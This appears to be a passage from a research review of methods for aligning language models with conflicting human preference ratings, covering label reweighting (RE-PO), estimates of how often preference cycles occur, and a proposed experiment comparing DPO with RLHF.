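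This makes sense if the rater clicked the wrong button. Some of the labels that received very low weights look like mistakes. In one example, the task was to answer with a single number, and the label favoured a response that gave the number and then a long series of unrelated questions and answers. But if a rater simply likes detail, the method could count a vote for the detailed answer as a vote for brevity.

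The gains on AlpacaEval 2 don't show which kind of dissent RE-PO removed. An AI judge picks one winner in each comparison, so a model that follows the dominant taste more closely could score higher even if dissenting raters liked it less. Rater identities may also have contributed little to the gains. On other data without rater identities, the researchers treated all labels as coming from one person, and RE-PO still raised Mistral's result with DPO from 28.5 to 35.5 percent.

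*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a related method that also weights comparisons by how reliable and consistent the raters seem. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating is better than reducing the ratings to a majority. This is compatible with the results of *RE-PO*, which also starts with every label and then reweights them. Neither team asked the raters in the minority whether they preferred the resulting model.

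### How often real preferences form cycles

The case for maximal lotteries depends partly on how common majority cycles are. No published study appears to measure how often they occur in real people's preferences among responses to the same prompt, and the available estimates are mostly theoretical. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of a cycle by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. A hundred responses contain 33 such groups. If three raters rank at random, each group has a 5.6 percent chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 85 percent. The bound doesn't show how much real raters' shared tastes would reduce this chance.

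The nearest real data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 was a Condorcet winner among a selected group of models, meaning it beat each of the others more than half the time. The same data violated stricter conditions for a consistent ranking. But these results compare whole models across many prompts, and a much stronger model can beat all its rivals overall even if preferences among answers to particular prompts often form cycles.

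*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses a larger set of Arena votes, with 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. To test whether cyclic patterns in the votes are due to chance, it fits a Bradley-Terry model to them and simulates 2,000 sets of votes from that model. If the real votes are more cyclic than nearly all the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. However, according to the paper, combining votes from different people and prompts can itself create cyclic patterns, and the website chose which models to compare.

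A cyclic pattern of this kind can also occur without a majority cycle. In the five-rater example, the errors of the Bradley-Terry fit form a cycle even though a majority prefers A to each of the other two options.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately built cycles from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 cases. The datasets are useful for testing whether a preference model can represent cycles, but they don't measure how often raters produce them.

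Researchers could measure how often majority cycles occur without training a model. They could ask ten or more people to rank the same four or five responses to each of several hundred prompts, then count the prompts with a majority cycle and those with a Condorcet winner. An odd number of raters would avoid ties. Researchers would also need to resample the raters, because a cycle that depends on one person's vote may not exist in the wider population. The most useful measurement would be how often cycles involve the best responses.

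### A trial of both routes on the same ratings

No published trial appears to have trained models with both DPO and full RLHF on the same conflicting human ratings and compared how the two methods resolved the conflicts. Shirali and colleagues came close, but they simulated the raters and compared reward scores rather than trained policies. Such a trial could test a prediction from Gölz and colleagues, who proved that with unrestricted models and the same β, the two methods produce the same policy however much raters disagree.

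A trial could start with prompts with a short, a thorough and a clumsy answer, as in the five-rater example. Borda and majority rule then favour different answers, so the result would show which rule each route follows. Each rater would rank all three answers, and the researchers would record who gave each ranking. Both routes would use the same comparisons, reference policy and β, and the reward model would start from the same network as the policy.

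The two routes would probably differ somewhat even if raters agreed. To isolate the effect of disagreement, the researchers could form three panels from the same pool of raters, with 60 percent preferring short answers in the first, 75 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third. Each panel would have the same number of raters and judge the same pairs. If the routes differed by the same amount for every panel, disagreement would be an unlikely cause.

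The experiment should also vary how the labels are spread across prompts. In one version, ten people would judge each prompt. In the other, one person would judge each prompt, and the same number of labels would cover ten times as many prompts. If DPO generalises less well across prompts, it should have more trouble balancing opposing votes in the second version, and the gap between the routes should grow.

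The main outcome would be how much each route changed the odds of a short answer relative to a thorough one on new prompts. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two trained models takes roughly 1,600 prompts per model when each gives short answers about half the time. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same method can differ. People from both sides of the dispute should judge the answers, because an AI judge might favor the answers one side prefers.
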